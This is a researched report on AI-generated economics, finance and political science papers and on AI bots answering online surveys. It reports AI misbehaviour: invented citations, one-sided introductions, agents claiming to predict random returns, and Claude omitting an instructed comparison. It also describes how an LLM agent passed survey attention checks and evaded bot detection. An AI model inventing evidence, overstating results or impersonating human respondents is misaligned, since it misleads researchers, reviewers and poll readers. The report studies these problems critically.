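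Novy-Marx and Velikov's *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, a post for Harvard Law School's forum on corporate governance, reports that the mining and testing took about 24 hours of computing and that each paper then took less than a minute. For the journal version, they used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.1, and wrote four papers for each of the 95 signals. Penn State reported that these 380 papers took roughly 12 hours, which is about two minutes each.

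The journal version also assigned the theories more systematically. Novy-Marx and Velikov's online summary of the project lists the four approaches as slow diffusion of information, production-based pricing, consumption-based pricing and a free choice by the model. Operating Liquidity Margin shows how easily one result can fit them all. Current assets include cash, inventories and unpaid customer bills, so a company with a high ratio holds a lot of these relative to its profit. Suppose that such companies later earned higher stock returns. The following explanations illustrate the approaches and do not come from the generated papers.

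A slow-diffusion theory could hold that investors watch profits closely but take months to notice the balance sheet, so the share price of a company with plentiful current assets rises late. Under a production-based theory, returns reflect companies' investment decisions. A company might tie up money in inventory and customer credit only when it expects a high return, which its shareholders would then earn. Under a consumption-based theory, households want higher returns for owning shares that fall when households have to cut spending. Unsold goods and customers' unpaid bills are a burden in a recession, so these shares would be risky and pay more on average. A language model that isn't limited to one theory could combine all three.

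If the companies had earned lower returns instead, the explanations would need only small changes. For example, one could be that plentiful current assets make a company safer in a recession, so investors accept a lower return.

The theories have different implications. If investors are slow to notice something, the extra return should shrink once they have read about it in a journal, but if the return compensates them for a real risk, it should last. However, all the papers on a signal are based on the same report, and its results cannot support one theory over another. A reader who saw only one paper would find a hypothesis followed by evidence that appears to confirm it.

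### HARKing

This is HARKing, a term from a 1998 article by Norbert Kerr. A prediction made in advance could be wrong, so data that agree with it give it some support. Because a theory written to fit a result could not have failed on that result, presenting it as though it had come first falsely implies that the result tested it.

Forming a theory after seeing the data is not always a mistake. Novy-Marx and Velikov cited Isaac Newton, who, according to legend, saw the apple fall before thinking of gravity. Newton's theory then made predictions about the planets and the tides that could have been wrong. They also pointed out that reviewers and editors encourage HARKing by asking for an "economic story" even when the researcher who found a useful empirical result is the wrong person to provide one.

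In *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing*, Chen (2025), an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, went further and argued that looking at the data first is usually the better method in economics. Chen treats an idea's measured quality as its true quality plus random error. The idea with the best measurement tends to have a favourable error, so the measurement overstates its quality. But that idea is still better on average than one picked without looking at the data. Chen simulates 100 ideas whose true quality and error each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If theory allows any of them, the best-looking idea has an average measured quality of about 3.5 and an average true quality of about 1.8, compared with 0 for an idea picked at random.

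Chen accepts that theorising first also has an advantage. Researchers who have to commit to a theory in advance cannot hide a poor one behind data mining, so poor theories tend to get weeded out. Which method is better depends on whether this effect is stronger than the benefit of learning from the data. Chen thinks learning from the data is usually better when datasets are huge and theories are mature.

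The argument assumes that theories can be wrong and that somebody eventually re-examines the chosen idea using new data. An automated pipeline makes that re-examination hard because it can add hundreds of papers in a day, while new returns arrive only once a month and a convincing test may need years of them. Chen's result also concerns a researcher who reports only the best idea, whereas the pipeline writes up every signal above a threshold and gives each one several theories.

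### What 30,000 tests produce by chance

Suppose 30,000 signals are all worthless. If each is tested at the 5% level, about 30,000 × 0.05 = 1,500 will still look significant. If the tests are independent, the number will nearly always fall between 1,400 and 1,600. Someone could discard the other 28,500 results and publish 1,500 "findings" without making up any numbers. Writing four papers on each finding, each with a different theory, would produce 6,000 papers in about eight days at the speed Penn State reported.

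A researcher who tries 20 signals and reports the one that worked makes the same mistake, but circulates one false finding instead of 1,500. Other researchers might test one finding carefully, but they are unlikely to test 1,500, and the false findings could make real ones harder to find. Rerunning an automated search also takes little effort whenever someone adds more accounting items or another way of combining them.

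At least some of the real signals had value. If none had, about 854 of the 17,074 should have passed the first test, but 7,102 did. Because the signals overlap, luck could move the count far from 854. But Chen and colleagues found that most strategies from a similar search were only weakly correlated, and that many kept earning returns in later years. A more plausible explanation than luck is that many accounting ratios carry some information about returns.

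The later tests improve the list considerably. They remove signals that only repeat known patterns, and a fluke has to pass several versions of the analysis. But the tests use the same companies and years, so a signal that passes one version by chance will often pass the next. If the six tests were independent, fewer than one worthless signal in a million would pass them all. If they were all effectively the same test, as many as 854 worthless signals could pass. The actual tests are somewhere between these extremes, so we can't work out from the thresholds alone how many of the final 96 signals are flukes.

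Novy-Marx and Velikov kept the threshold at 1.96 for every test in the table, regardless of how many signals they tested. The simplest correction for multiple testing divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For 17,074 signals, this raises the threshold to about 4.7, although that is too strict when many of the signals overlap. An explicit rule can greatly reduce false findings by agents that analyse data themselves. *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) tested three commercial agents on simulated samples in which returns were unpredictable. The agents reported that they could forecast returns in 16–44% of these samples, but in only 0–3% when told to apply a 5% rule covering everything they had tried.

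Even with a stricter threshold, the filters as Novy-Marx and Velikov described them would not test whether the surviving signals kept working in a later period, although the two researchers recommended more testing on new data for the field as a whole. No threshold can show that a theory is right, either, because a signal that truly predicts returns still fits all four explanations as well as it did before.

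### Invented citations and missing reviews

Some of the generated papers cite work that does not exist. In a preliminary check, Novy-Marx and Velikov found that most citations to foundational papers in top finance journals were accurate. The model occasionally made up references to more specific or more recent work. The working paper does not give an error rate.

The working paper set out plans for a proper evaluation, but none of this was complete when Novy-Marx and Velikov released it. They intended to look up every citation in academic databases and to compare the hypotheses with the statistical results. If a hypothesis predicted a stronger effect among small companies, for example, they would check whether the data showed one. They were also considering asking finance professors whether the proposed theories made economic sense. The working paper's abstract mentions that the generated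 papers sometimes cite "imagined" literature. The journal version's abstract doesn't, but this isn't enough to show that the newer model had stopped inventing references.

The working paper also lists as a strength that Claude's summaries of the results highlighted the tests in which a signal did particularly well. Human authors do this too, but an introduction that leaves out the weaker tests makes the evidence look stronger than it is, and here Claude wrote every introduction under the same instructions to begin with the strongest result.

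Penn State called the papers "publication-ready" and nearly indistinguishable from human work. Neither its article nor the working paper reports that anyone submitted a generated paper to a journal, or asked reviewers to tell generated papers from human ones. The *Journal of Economic Literature* accepted the article about the experiment, but that is little evidence of how the 380 generated papers would have done. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) cites a study which found that AI-drafted accounting papers were polished but not ready for a top journal. It also cites a guide for economics referees, which says that most submissions are correct and the decision often depends on whether they are important. A technically sound paper about the change in common stock divided by rent could easily be rejected as unimportant. It might do better at a journal that judges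 only whether the analysis is correct.

### Benefits and dangers

Novy-Marx and Velikov think the technology could help people who now lack the resources to do research, make it cheaper to replicate published results, and let researchers move between data and theory much faster. Velikov told Penn State that he was far from believing everyone in his profession would lose their jobs. He said AI would probably raise standards.

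Their main worry is "industrialized HARKing", but they also showed how automated papers could distort citation counts. Each generated paper cites at least three works by Novy-Marx and four by Velikov. If Google Scholar indexed one paper for each of the 96 signals, the two would gain at least 288 and 384 citations. If it counted all three versions separately, they would gain at least 864 and 1,152. Somebody could also create a whole field of generated papers that cite each other. They thought it highly likely that some researchers were already using language models to get more publications and citations, although they had no cases to report.

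They propose checking references automatically and having authors disclose how they used AI, including for the hypotheses. They also want readers to judge an economic theory partly by its predictions beyond the result it was written to explain. For Operating Liquidity Margin, each of the four papers would need to make a prediction that the other three do not. The slow-diffusion paper, for instance, might predict a stronger effect among companies that few analysts follow. A language model could also write such predictions in seconds, but it could not determine in advance which ones the data would support.

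### Whether people were already doing this

One could object that the pipeline only automates a bad habit, since finance researchers searched for patterns and wrote theories around them long before language models. Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They compared 200 published predictors of stock returns with signals found by searching about 29,000 accounting ratios for a t-statistic above 2, using the same period as each predictor's original study. To make the comparison fair, they scaled every strategy to an average return of 1% a month in that period.

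After the original period ended, the published predictors kept 53% of their return and the mined ones 51%. Years of theory and peer review therefore added 0.02 percentage points a month. A search using only data from 1963 to 1980 found most of the subjects that later appeared in journals, including share issuance, debt issuance and inventory growth, in some cases decades before publication. Predictors that the original authors explained as payment for risk did no better than the mined ones, and if anything worse. Chen and colleagues wrote that it was hard to reject the idea that academic discovery in this field "is, itself, data mining".

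The objection is therefore largely right about how the research was done, at least for articles published between 1973 and 2016, the years the study covers. A mined signal also isn't necessarily worthless, since about half of its return survived on average. But the objection doesn't account for the change in quantity. Researchers took more than four decades to publish the 200 predictors, while the pipeline wrote 380 papers in half a day. If each paper went to a journal that requires two reviews, they would need 760 reviews from people who are already hard to recruit.

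Automation also removes a reason for authors to choose theories they find believable. When papers took longer to produce, someone who published a theory had to stake their reputation on it and defend it at seminars and conferences, often for years. Few people would put their name to four incompatible explanations of one ratio, but a pipeline can spread them across several papers, and its operator doesn't have to believe any of them.

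Language models will not necessarily produce a flood of such papers. Velikov's reading list, *Finance & Econometrics Applications*, includes an argument by the economist Arin Dube that they have not increased the number of NBER working papers, because good ideas are scarcer than research assistance. The pipeline avoids that limit only by doing without good ideas, and the economists who write NBER working papers have less need to do that than most. Other systems have followed, and some now carry out the whole study. The list includes 22 finance papers that Alejandro Lopez-Lira, one of Chen's co-authors, produced from start to finish with an automated system, and it describes Lopez-Lira as looking for collaborators to submit papers to journals.

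## Policy and political science papers produced by AI agents

The finance pipeline ran a fixed set of tests and used a language model only for the theory and the prose. In the University of Zurich's Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE), AI agents choose a policy to evaluate, find data, estimate the policy's effect and write the paper, all without human guidance. David Yanagizawa-Drott, a professor at the university's Social Catalyst Lab, had launched the project by February 2026. Most policies around the world are never rigorously evaluated, as *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) pointed out, and an automated system might be able to evaluate them.

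### How the Zurich agents write a paper

Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* describes a pipeline run by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the model Claude Opus 4.6. Claude proposes research questions and other models rank them. Claude then writes scripts in the statistical language R and downloads public data. SourcePulse's *ape-papers* gives the US Census and the Bureau of Labor Statistics as example sources. If the data for a question are unavailable, the agent is supposed to switch to another question instead of inventing data.

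Most of the papers use difference-in-differences. Suppose employment rises by 5 percentage points in states that adopt a policy and by 3 points in states that don't. The method attributes the extra 2 points to the policy. This is correct only if employment would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the policy, which no calculation can prove. An agent can quickly check whether employment followed the same trend in both groups in earlier years. It also has to find out whether something else affected employment in the adopting states at the same time, which the dataset may not show.

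The draft then goes through six stages: an advisor's review, a check of any theory, a review of the tables and figures, a review of the prose, simulated referee reports, and revision. Eleven models from seven companies help rank ideas, review drafts, check code and judge the results, so that no model evaluates its own work. Automated checks also look for fabricated data in the code and rerun the analysis. A paper that fails these checks receives extra losses on its record in the project's tournament.

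### A tournament with a language model as judge

The tournament compares the agents' papers with each other and with 43 recent articles by people, nine from the *American Economic Review* and 34 from the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. A language model reads two papers without being told which is AI-generated and picks the better one. The tournament swaps the order of the papers because models can favour one for its position. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was the judge in February, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite later replaced it. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) reports that the judge is instructed to reward novel questions, openness about limitations and credible methods, even when a study finds no effect.

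The ranking uses Microsoft's TrueSkill system, which estimates each paper's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. A paper's score is the estimate minus three times the uncertainty, so a paper cannot reach the top through one or two lucky wins. For example, a paper with an estimate of 30 and an uncertainty of 2 scores 24, which ranks it above a newcomer with an estimate of 33 and an uncertainty of 5, which scores 18.

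By 13 April 2026 the agents had written 1,000 papers. Li (2026) reported the same month, in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, that human papers won 82.9% of head-to-head match-ups. Zampa also gives average Elo ratings (the type of score used in chess) of 1743 for the human papers and 1263 for the AI papers.

These results rest on the judgments of one small model. Zampa warned that the judge's training data may have included the human articles, or earlier drafts of them, in which case the comparison would not be truly blind.

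In another test with AI judges, human researchers came last. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) quotes the study, by Serafin Grundl, in which language models ranked code and write-ups from human researchers and three AI agents. The agents used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, and finished in that order. Two of the three judges, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, also had entries in the comparison, but the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had none and produced the same ranking. Differences in the human work may explain much of the contrast with Zurich, where the agents competed against articles that had already passed review at leading journals. We can't tell from either ranking whether an economist would have agreed with the judges.

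### Weak ideas and better execution

Li, at Tsinghua University, tried to find out why the Zurich papers lost. Li compared 912 of them with 41 of the human articles, scoring each paper's idea separately from its execution. A language model condensed each abstract and introduction into a paragraph of 120–150 words that described the idea without the results. Two other models, trained on thousands of past publication decisions, estimated the probability that the idea was "exceptional", meaning suitable for a top journal. The average was 47.1% for the human papers and 16.5% for the AI papers. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite assessed execution by reading the full papers and scoring six aspects from 1 to 5. The human papers averaged 4.38 and the AI papers 3.84.

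Li put the two gaps on a common scale by dividing each by the typical spread of its scores. This measure, Cohen's d, was 2.23 for ideas and 0.90 for execution. Li attributes about 71% of the overall gap to ideas, which is 2.23 ÷ (2.23 + 0.90). The percentage is less reliable than it seems, because a noisier measure of either quality would have produced a smaller d and changed the split. The idea models had also learned to recognise what prestigious journals publish, and every human paper came from such a journal. Li acknowledged that the models' training data came mainly from management research. Their ratings of the AI papers also differed widely, with one model giving them an average 31% chance of being exceptional and the other 2%.

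The AI papers did about as well as the human ones on robustness checks, which test whether a result survives reasonable changes to the analysis. They did worst on explaining why an effect occurs. Only seven of the 912 AI papers beat the median human paper on both idea and execution. About a quarter of human papers would be expected to do so if the two qualities were unrelated, as they nearly were in Li's data.

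Li also found that 74% of the AI papers used difference-in-differences, compared with 24% of the human ones. The pipeline looks for policies that changed on a known date, and this method suits them. Its papers rarely address questions that need an experiment, a new survey or a different kind of model.

Zampa, at the Geneva Graduate Institute, studied a related weakness, using nearly 1.7 million economics abstracts to measure how crowded the literature was around each Zurich paper. For AI papers, a one-standard-deviation increase in crowding was associated with a gain of 45 Elo points, which is less than a tenth of the gap between AI and human papers. The estimate for human papers was only 11 points. Zampa interprets this to mean that agents work better where their training text contained many similar studies.

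This is plausible, but the comparison includes only 41 human papers. The uncertainty range around their 11 points, −34 to 56, includes the 45 points found for the AI papers. The difference between the groups was statistically significant for TrueSkill scores but not for Elo. The judge may also prefer topics it knows well. Zampa acknowledged this problem and called for human evaluators and a larger sample of human papers.

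### How many of the papers are wrong

Because a tournament can rank papers without establishing that any of them is correct, Yanagizawa-Drott and a colleague, Olaf Willner, used an AI verifier to check 1,000 APE papers. *The Economist* reported the results in November 2026, in a passage quoted in Cowen's *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (2026). Every paper had errors, and 842 had at least one severe error, some of which invalidated the main result. Papers are supposed to pass all six review stages before they enter the tournament, so the simulated review seems to have missed many errors.

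*The Economist* also arranged a comparison with human work. Refine, a company that verifies research, took 100 random papers accepted by the top five economics journals in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models examined them, and a person reviewed the serious errors. They flagged 4,158 issues, more than 40 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. The two checks used different methods, and the AI verifier may have raised false alarms. Even if half of the 842 papers had been flagged wrongly, 42% of the total would still contain a severe error. APE already had 1,000 papers in April, so the check of its papers may mostly reflect models from early 2026.

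*Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine research agents on a public benchmark for numbers that their evidence did not support. Most of these numbers were real values from the agents' own files, attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run. Readers may find this type of error difficult to notice, and checking only that a number appears somewhere in the output would miss nearly all cases. Somebody has to trace each number back to the result it is supposed to describe.

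### A vote-by-mail study in under an hour

In 2020 Andy Hall, a professor of political economy at Stanford, and three co-authors published a study of universal vote-by-mail, in which every voter receives a postal ballot. They compared counties in California, Utah and Washington that adopted it at different times, and concluded that it did not favour either party. Hall later asked Claude Code to reproduce the results and extend them to the elections of 2020, 2022 and 2024. Claude collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote a new paper in less than an hour. Hall released it on 3 January 2026.

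Graham Straus, a doctoral student at UCLA, then redid the extension without AI and checked Claude's work for mistakes. In *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend a Published Political Science Paper?*, Straus and Hall (2026) found that Claude had reproduced the original estimates exactly. Claude also found the correct first election for 29 of the 30 California counties that had adopted a state law called the Voter's Choice Act. It put Imperial County's adoption in 2024 instead of 2025, a mistake Straus also made at first because the official website was unclear. Claude's vote and turnout data correlated with Straus's at above 0.999 for the elections they both covered.

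The main estimates were close too. They are in percentage points:

| Effect of universal vote-by-mail | Original study, to 2018 | Claude, to 2024 | Straus, same definition | Straus, counting every county that mailed ballots to all voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic vote share | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Turnout | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The last column reflects a problem that nobody could find by rerunning the code. Claude counted a California county as having universal vote-by-mail only after it adopted the Voter's Choice Act, which was correct for the original period. But California began sending ballots to all voters during the pandemic and later made this permanent, so from 2020 onwards the counties Claude used for comparison also had universal vote-by-mail. By then every county in Utah and Washington had it too, so the new elections contained almost none of the contrast that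 the method needs. The estimates remained small under either definition. But the error came from not knowing about a change in the law, and a similar error could have reversed the conclusion of another study.

Claude also left out the 2020 and 2024 races for governor and senator in Utah and Washington, although the original study had included such races. It did not calculate turnout for 2022, although it had the necessary numbers. Hall had told Claude to compare the periods before and after 2018, but it did not. Straus ran that comparison with the same specification as in the table and found that the estimated effect on the Democratic vote share was 1.9 points lower in the later period.

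Claude did worst on the analyses it added itself. One table combined many unrelated checks without explaining them. According to the paper, another analysis used only counties that eventually adopted the law, but the code appeared to include others. Claude also kept poor records of how it collected the data.

Straus and Hall still called the extension "remarkably good" and thought a person could easily have made most of the smaller mistakes. In *The 100x Research Institution*, Hall estimated that Claude's work cost about $10 at Claude Opus 4.5 prices, compared with $1,040 for two days of a skilled graduate student's time. But the test was favourable to Claude. It covered one paper, and people had already prepared the question, research design and data files, which the Zurich agents have to prepare themselves. Hall also knew the subject well enough to write good instructions.

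### Whether agents p-hack

Hall worried that agents would encourage what he called "p-hacking on steroids". In a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper, *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) also warned that agents make it fast and cheap to try many versions of an analysis.

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) separates two reasons an analysis can go wrong. An analyst may choose a poor method through lack of skill, or may have the skill but let the desired answer influence the choice. Economists usually assume that authors in leading journals are skilled, so they worry mainly about career pressure. AI agents don't face career pressure themselves, but the people they work for may. An agent can also go wrong without any pressure, as in Liu's simulations, where finance agents often reported that they could predict random returns.

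Scott Cunningham, an economist at Baylor University, looked for p-hacking in the Zurich papers. He had Claude Code extract all 651 papers then available and sent them to OpenAI for analysis (Digital Humanities Now, *Claude Code 35*, 2026). He also wanted to examine agents' assumptions about how human researchers use rhetoric to present findings. A single paper may not mention the analyses that the agent tried and dropped, but a large collection can reveal suspicious patterns, such as too many results just past the significance threshold.

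Those analyses may be recorded in the agent's log. In *Claude Code 50*, from May 2026, Cunningham wrote that Claude Code logs everything it does in a project, including work it later abandons. With a complete log, a reviewer could count the analyses that came before the published one, which was never possible with a human researcher's memory. But the log is stored on the researcher's computer, so a journal would have to trust the author to hand over all of it.

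Shin proposes testing the chosen analysis on data held back before the search. An analysis that fitted the first dataset by luck will probably do worse on the held-back data. This works well for forecasts, where new data keep arriving, but is harder for a policy that only a few states have adopted. Hall instead built a tool that lets readers make their own design choices and see how the vote-by-mail results change, according to the Niskanen Center's *Can AI vibe research replace social science*.

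Selection can also happen after the agents have finished. APE publishes all its papers, including the failures, so readers can see the evaluations that found nothing. But someone who submitted only the papers with significant results to journals would mislead the editors, as with the mined finance signals, even if no agent had p-hacked and every number was correct.

### When a paper with real data is fake

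A paper with real data and working code is not fabricated in the way an invented survey is. Its supporters can also argue that it is useful, because a local official who wants to know whether a policy worked often has no study at all, and an automated one with public data and code at least gives other people something to check. Published human research has many faults too. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, used a language model to check the data and code behind 4,452 economics articles, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460. *The Economist* also described a study in which AI reproduced 48 social science papers from their raw data and a description of the method. Where the results differed, the fault lay with the AI about as often as with the original human work.

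The Harvard economist Jason Furman has published newer examples. In August 2026 he built a system that turns a topic, often a single line, into a complete paper written by Claude. Furman explains in *AI-Generated Economics Papers* that the system writes and time-stamps its plan of analysis before it sees the results, and that it will not release a paper containing a number it cannot trace. One of the five papers on the site, a 65-page study dated 2 October, examines whether new data centres raise local electricity prices. It finds no detectable change for households. Its robustness checks rule out only decreases of more than about 5% and increases of more than about 4.5%, so an increase that households would notice is still possible.

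After seeing Furman's site, Irwin wrote in *AI economic research is getting really good* (2026) that AI tools had become "shockingly good" at much of what economists do. Furman was more cautious, warning readers on the site that nobody has verified, edited or reviewed the papers, that they may contain mistakes, and that they do not represent his views.

The case against automated papers is that anyone could remove such a notice, add a human name and submit the file to a journal. Editors and reviewers would then assume that the author had chosen the design for good reasons, knew the policy's history and had looked into odd results. If the rate of severe errors in the Zurich papers is even roughly right, most such submissions would contain an important error but look like expert work. A false evaluation can also do more harm than no evaluation, because an official might act on it.

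It therefore makes more sense to call a real-data paper fake because of what its author claims about it than because a machine wrote it. The Zurich and Furman papers are openly labelled experiments, but they would be deceptive if someone submitted them as research that a person had carried out and checked. An author who admits using AI but has not checked the paper may be honest, but still leaves the checking to reviewers. A paper's category can also change, as in Hall's case. Claude's extension was an unchecked draft when it came out, and Straus's audit later identified its strengths and errors.

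Some papers will still be hard to classify. In *Claude Code 29*, Cunningham describes producing one on marijuana legalisation and the labour market in about three and a half hours while watching Netflix. The data were real, the method was standard, and a trained economist was present for at least part of the time. Cunningham thinks the important test is whether papers like this get past the editor's desk at specialist journals, where most economists publish, rather than whether they can compete at the *American Economic Review*. Specialist journals get many competent papers on familiar policies, which is also the kind of work agents do best.

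The number of people who could produce such papers is still limited but probably growing. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reported that 81% of 1,260 social scientists surveyed in February and March had tried chatbots for research, but only 20% used coding agents. Those who did posted more working papers, though this may be because productive researchers adopt new tools sooner. Checking has not sped up as much. Claude wrote the vote-by-mail paper in less than an hour, but Straus needed several days to find what was wrong with it.

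## Invented survey answers and interview data

Straus could check Claude's vote-by-mail paper because counties publish their election results, but readers can't see professors' answers to a confidential survey and have to trust the author. In October 2021, *Higher Education Quarterly*, a Wiley journal, published an article based on a survey that never took place.

### A survey nobody conducted

The article reported that money from right-wing donors made academics in political science, economics and philosophy departments feel pressure to hire and promote people they considered inferior. The abstract, which Ziemnick quoted at length in *Sokal III*, described the effect as "large to very large". The authors, "Sage Owens" and "Kal Avers-Lynde III", whose initials spell SOKAL III, gave their affiliation as the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

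The hoax article claimed that 83% of the academics approached had answered its survey. *Another 'Sokal' Hoax?*, Kelderman's (2021) report for the Chronicle of Higher Education, quotes a member of the journal's editorial board who had not reviewed the paper: "Good luck getting 5 percent of faculty to respond." One of the anonymous hoaxers told Kelderman that no referee had asked for the data or checked whether the listed universities were real, and that two other journals had rejected the paper at once, but only because it lacked an international focus. The hoaxer is the only source for these claims, since the editors did not answer Kelderman's questions.

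In *Journal publishes, then retracts, hoax study claiming right-wing money pressures faculty*, the hoaxer also told The College Fix that "we did not even create fake data", because nobody asked to see any. The tables were just numbers typed into a document. The hoaxer said the regression model was also wrong, in a way any competent social scientist should have noticed. Reviewers had no way of knowing whether the survey took place, but they could see the model.

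People outside the journal exposed the hoax. "Owens" had emailed UnKoch My Campus, a group that campaigns against conservative donors' influence on universities, and asked it to promote the study. The group contacted UCLA, which confirmed that neither author worked there. On 29 November Steven Hayward pointed out in *Latest academic hoax is a doozy* (Power Line, 2021) that the authors did not seem to exist. He also found no trace of one foundation named as a donor, and another had closed years earlier. The journal retracted the article on 2 December. The hoaxers hinted that they had published 15 more fake papers but did not name any.

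All these clues were outside the survey results. A more careful fraudster could have used a real name, real foundations and a response rate of 12%, and readers would have had much less evidence of the fraud.

### Machine respondents in honest surveys

An honest researcher can also publish invented answers without knowing it. Many social scientists recruit respondents through companies that pay people a small sum for each online survey. If a program answers in a person's place, the researcher truthfully reports a real survey, but some of the respondents are not people. Sometimes the fake responses are obvious. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that received 32 responses in three weeks. The total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth week, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses, though they might not have noticed if there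 had been only 20 extra.

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) tested how well a program could pass as a survey respondent. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, published the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that November. For each run, the program received a persona with an age, education, income, home state and party, drawn to resemble the US population. OpenAI's o4-mini then answered the questions one by one, using the persona and its earlier answers. The program also imitated a person's reading speed and typing. Its general instructions did not cover particular questions.

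Survey researchers screen out careless respondents and simple bots with attention checks, which are questions that anybody who reads them should get right. Westwood gave the program 20 of these checks 300 times each, and it passed all but 10 of the 6,000 trials (99.8%). He also set it tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. The program declined 97.7% of them, as a person would. It was worse at imitating ordinary ignorance. It named 74.8% of state capitals correctly, which Westwood considered unrealistically high.

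He then calculated that in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, 10 to 52 fake respondents per poll would have put the other candidate ahead. The polls had 1,599 respondents on average, so a lead of one percentage point is about 16 people, and 17 extra answers for the other candidate would reverse it. It would have taken 55 to 97 fake respondents to give that candidate a lead outside the margin of error.

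Westwood did not interfere with a real poll. An attacker would also need accounts with the survey company, and the company would have to select those accounts for the poll. He thought polls that recruit people by postal address were probably immune. A careful reader would already have treated a lead of 16 people as a tie.

When Westwood repeated a well-known experiment on whether Americans would support a military strike against a democracy, the program correctly guessed the researchers' hypothesis in 85% of trials in one version and 96% in the other. Respondents who know the hypothesis may give answers that support it, and the researcher would have no reason to doubt an expected result.

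### What the survey companies replied

The companies agreed that such a program was possible but disputed that it was common. Andrew Gordon, a researcher at the survey company Prolific, argued in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* that passing one survey is much easier than keeping an account for months on a platform that checks identities and devices. He also objected that Westwood had never compared the program's answers with those of real people. Verasight's *Solving the existential threat of large language models to online survey research* accepted the warning and recommended the company's own verified panel as the solution.

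Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, complained that the debate mixed up people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them a link, and agents that operate undetected on a platform without human involvement. Westwood had demonstrated only an agent that was given a link. PNAS rejected the reply. Two of the five authors, including Gordon, have worked for or advised Prolific.

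Leib Litman, a co-founder of the survey company CloudResearch, thinks people are a bigger problem for online surveys than bots. His team investigated accounts on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) that looked like bots, and showed these respondents pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English. As the Association for Psychological Science reported in *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, 96% of them gave the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. Video interviews confirmed that the accounts were run by people, though not by the Americans the researchers were paying to survey.

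Gordon and colleagues then checked about 4,800 responses from 12 companies for AI use and flagged fewer than 1%, compared with around 16% of another 400 responses from MTurk. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detector. Westwood objected in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) that nobody outside Prolific could test the detector. Rothschild and colleagues make the same complaint about Westwood, who has not released his code.

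The best evidence so far comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), whose data and materials are public. The team first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person and on several AI agents. Some tests were useless because many real people failed them. The researchers kept the five that best separated people from machines and counted everyone who failed at least one.

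| Source of respondents | Number | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics Panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

These figures only approximate the number of machines, since someone at home might fail by looking up an answer or pasting in text, while a very good agent might pass. The samples are also small. But the choice of platform clearly matters, and MTurk had enough suspect responses to change a result. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. MTurk respondents found it significantly more acceptable than people tested in person did, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed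 the flagged responses. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

The cost of avoiding detection gives surveys some protection against people who fake responses for money. Westwood put the price of a fake response at about five cents, against typical pay of $1.50, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. But Zhang and colleagues' tests caught cheap agents. The only agent that consistently avoided detection cost $6.23 per survey to earn $1, and its designer knew the tests in advance. Someone who wants to influence a poll doesn't need to make a profit, though. At $6.23 each, 52 responses would cost about $324, plus the expense of getting the accounts.

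Stricter screening can also make results less accurate. In Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026), matching respondents to a list of registered voters had this effect because it removed genuine people. No platform can easily stop a real person from asking a chatbot for help with an open-ended question. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34% of a Prolific sample said they had done this. Those answers may be worthless to a researcher who studies how people explain their views in their own words.

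### Datasets and transcripts made to order

The 2021 hoaxers had no data file to show if a referee had asked for one. A dishonest author today could have a language model generate one, and several researchers have tested how convincing such a file would be.

For *What if ChatGPT generates quantitative research data?* (2024), Sop and Kurçer asked an early version of ChatGPT to fill in one tourism questionnaire for 400 imaginary people and another for 800. It produced tables ready for analysis, and the data looked ideal at first. More advanced tests showed that the answers were too strongly correlated and did not fit the questionnaire's expected structure. Sop and Kurçer concluded that ChatGPT could not yet produce data suitable for advanced analysis.

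Fabricated datasets have become harder to detect, at least in medicine. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o make 12 datasets and then had a customised version of ChatGPT improve them. The original 12 contained 103 signs of fabrication, including patients whose names did not match their gender and appointments at weekends, as Scimex explained in *Fake medical datasets created by ChatGPT are pretty hard to spot*. The improved versions contained 14, and four of the 12 passed as authentic. The test used clinical data, which contain names, ages and dates that can contradict each other. A survey file may contain only a grid of numbers from 1 to 5, which gives an investigator fewer possible contradictions to check.

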